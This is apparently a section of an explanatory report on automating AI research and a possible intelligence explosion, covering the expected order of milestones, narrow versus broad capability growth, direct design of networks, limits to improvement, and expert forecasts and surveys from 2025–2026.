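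For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described AI taking over AI development in a similar order. In their accounts, AI first becomes very good at programming, then gradually learns to do research. It begins as a tool that speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole projects.

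Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to become good at coding before it becomes good at research decisions, because it has far more code to learn from than records of good research decisions, and because a program can check whether code works. Events have followed this order so far. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but its research suggestions seldom beat a researcher's stronger decisions.

The order isn't certain, however. People often misjudge which skills will be hard to automate, which is one reason for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Current models still fail at some complex debugging, so their research judgement could catch up before they master coding.

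Broad competence will probably take longer than skill at AI research. The most striking achievements of 2026 that *From AGI to ASI* lists include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In all these fields, a computer can check much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in such subjects without accelerating in others, though they admit that "narrow" and "broad" abilities are much harder to separate in reality than in their model.

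Their condition for broad abilities to accelerate too is

strength of the narrow loop + change in how much efficiency helps broad abilities > 1

Suppose the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%. If each doubling helps broad abilities as much as the last one did, they will accelerate too. If the benefit falls by about 13% with each doubling, the two effects cancel and broad abilities grow at a steady rate. If it falls any faster, broad progress slows down while AI keeps getting better at improving AI. This could happen if better algorithms were enough for superhuman AI research, but other work needed data that was slow to collect.

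Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly distinguish a superintelligent AI researcher from a system that is superintelligent at everything, and they place 95 years of work by humans alone between the two. A machine could therefore design minds much better than any person and still be worse than experts at medicine or running a company.

Software gains will probably come before most hardware gains, because new chips take a long time to make. The two overlap, though, since AI already helps design chips. If AI takes several years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, as Lifland thinks fairly likely, improved hardware will probably arrive in time to contribute.

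### Where direct design could enter

None of the milestones requires direct design, since better training could produce a superhuman AI researcher and everything that follows. Field and colleagues mention programming improvements directly only as a possibility, and the milestone forecasts include no date for it.

Direct design will most likely begin after AI has become better than people at research. To design a mind directly, a system needs a theory that predicts how a change will affect the mind's behaviour, and finding one is a research problem that people have solved only for very small networks. GPT-6 Astra could already write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, so direct design might begin earlier with small parts of a system and extend to larger parts as the theory improves.

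As research sped up, a company would have more reason to try producing a successor without a long training run. At 250 times the human-only pace, research could make about 62 years of human-only progress during a three-month run, so the company would gain a great deal by avoiding one. It would also have plenty of AI labour but too little compute, and studying existing networks suits that situation because many of the experiments need little compute.

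But direct design might come late, because training would be improving over the same period. If AI researchers cut the length of a training run from three months to a week, direct design would save much less time. The networks would also be changing, so a theory that explained one generation of models might not fit the next. And a company in a race might choose to train another model rather than pause to understand the one it had.

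A theory of minds might never be found. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that a system trained on human writing may be limited to human concepts, an obstacle the report calls the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on an equally large amount of text that contained only the science known before Newton. A theory of minds might need equally unfamiliar concepts. But new physics requires physical experiments, whereas a system studying trained networks could run its experiments on a computer. If a machine can get past the barrier at all, the theory of minds is therefore one of the likelier places for it to do so.

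Training may also be good enough to reach superintelligence and go beyond it. Theoretical work on AIXI gives some reason to think so, though Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete.

### How much room there is above

The number of remaining steps also depends on where progress stops. Ord says that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. He lists those limits first, followed by several others that could end it sooner:

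- Perfect reasoning would still leave a system needing experiments, and some things, such as chaotic weather, would remain hard to predict.
- Resources could run out first. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
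- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stop it from getting as far as any of these limits.

A new kind of chip or a new algorithm could lift some of these limits, so improvement from one machine to the next might stall for years and then resume. Ord also mentions that a system could become so large and complex that it would be hard to improve further. Two intelligence explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

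Forethought's rough estimate is that better software alone might multiply effective compute by 10¹² before reaching physical limits, which is about 40 doublings. Better chip technology would raise the total to about 60 doublings, and expanding chip production to use all the energy captured on Earth would raise it to about 76. At 4.5 months per doubling, which is Chan and colleagues' estimate of the current pace of software progress, the 40 software doublings would take 15 years without acceleration.

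The increase in capability is harder to estimate. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the ECI, so 40 doublings would add about 180, roughly 11 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But this estimate assumes that the relationship holds far beyond any existing system, and a model would reach the top score on today's tests long before then. Nobody knows whether the last 20 doublings would make as much difference to what AI can do as the first 20.

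### What experts expect

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed agreed more about the early steps than the late ones. Their predictions diverged on what would happen once AI could develop AI on its own. Those at leading companies were generally more inclined to expect explosive growth than those at universities. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

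Those numbers don't represent the whole discipline. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Seven of the 25 were selected because they had published on self-improvement or related topics, and ten came through referrals and professional contacts. The interviews are also over a year old. Four participants described progress from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more, and by May 2026 METR had put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

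The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Clark can see unreleased models and internal data, but his company benefits when people believe AI is advancing quickly. The successor wouldn't have to be a large improvement, so this could happen without starting an intelligence explosion.

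The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

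Clark's odds and the panel's dates are more compatible than they look. If narrow abilities are far ahead of broad ones, a company could automate AI research in 2028 and still wait years for a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, doctors and managers. Forecasts can also depend as much on the wording of the question as on the evidence. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

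Outsiders may not see the later steps when they happen. Among the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve of the 25 interviewees mentioned staying ahead of competitors as a reason for secrecy. Ten mentioned scarce compute, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own automated researchers. The need for revenue and investors came up in ten interviews as a reason for public release.
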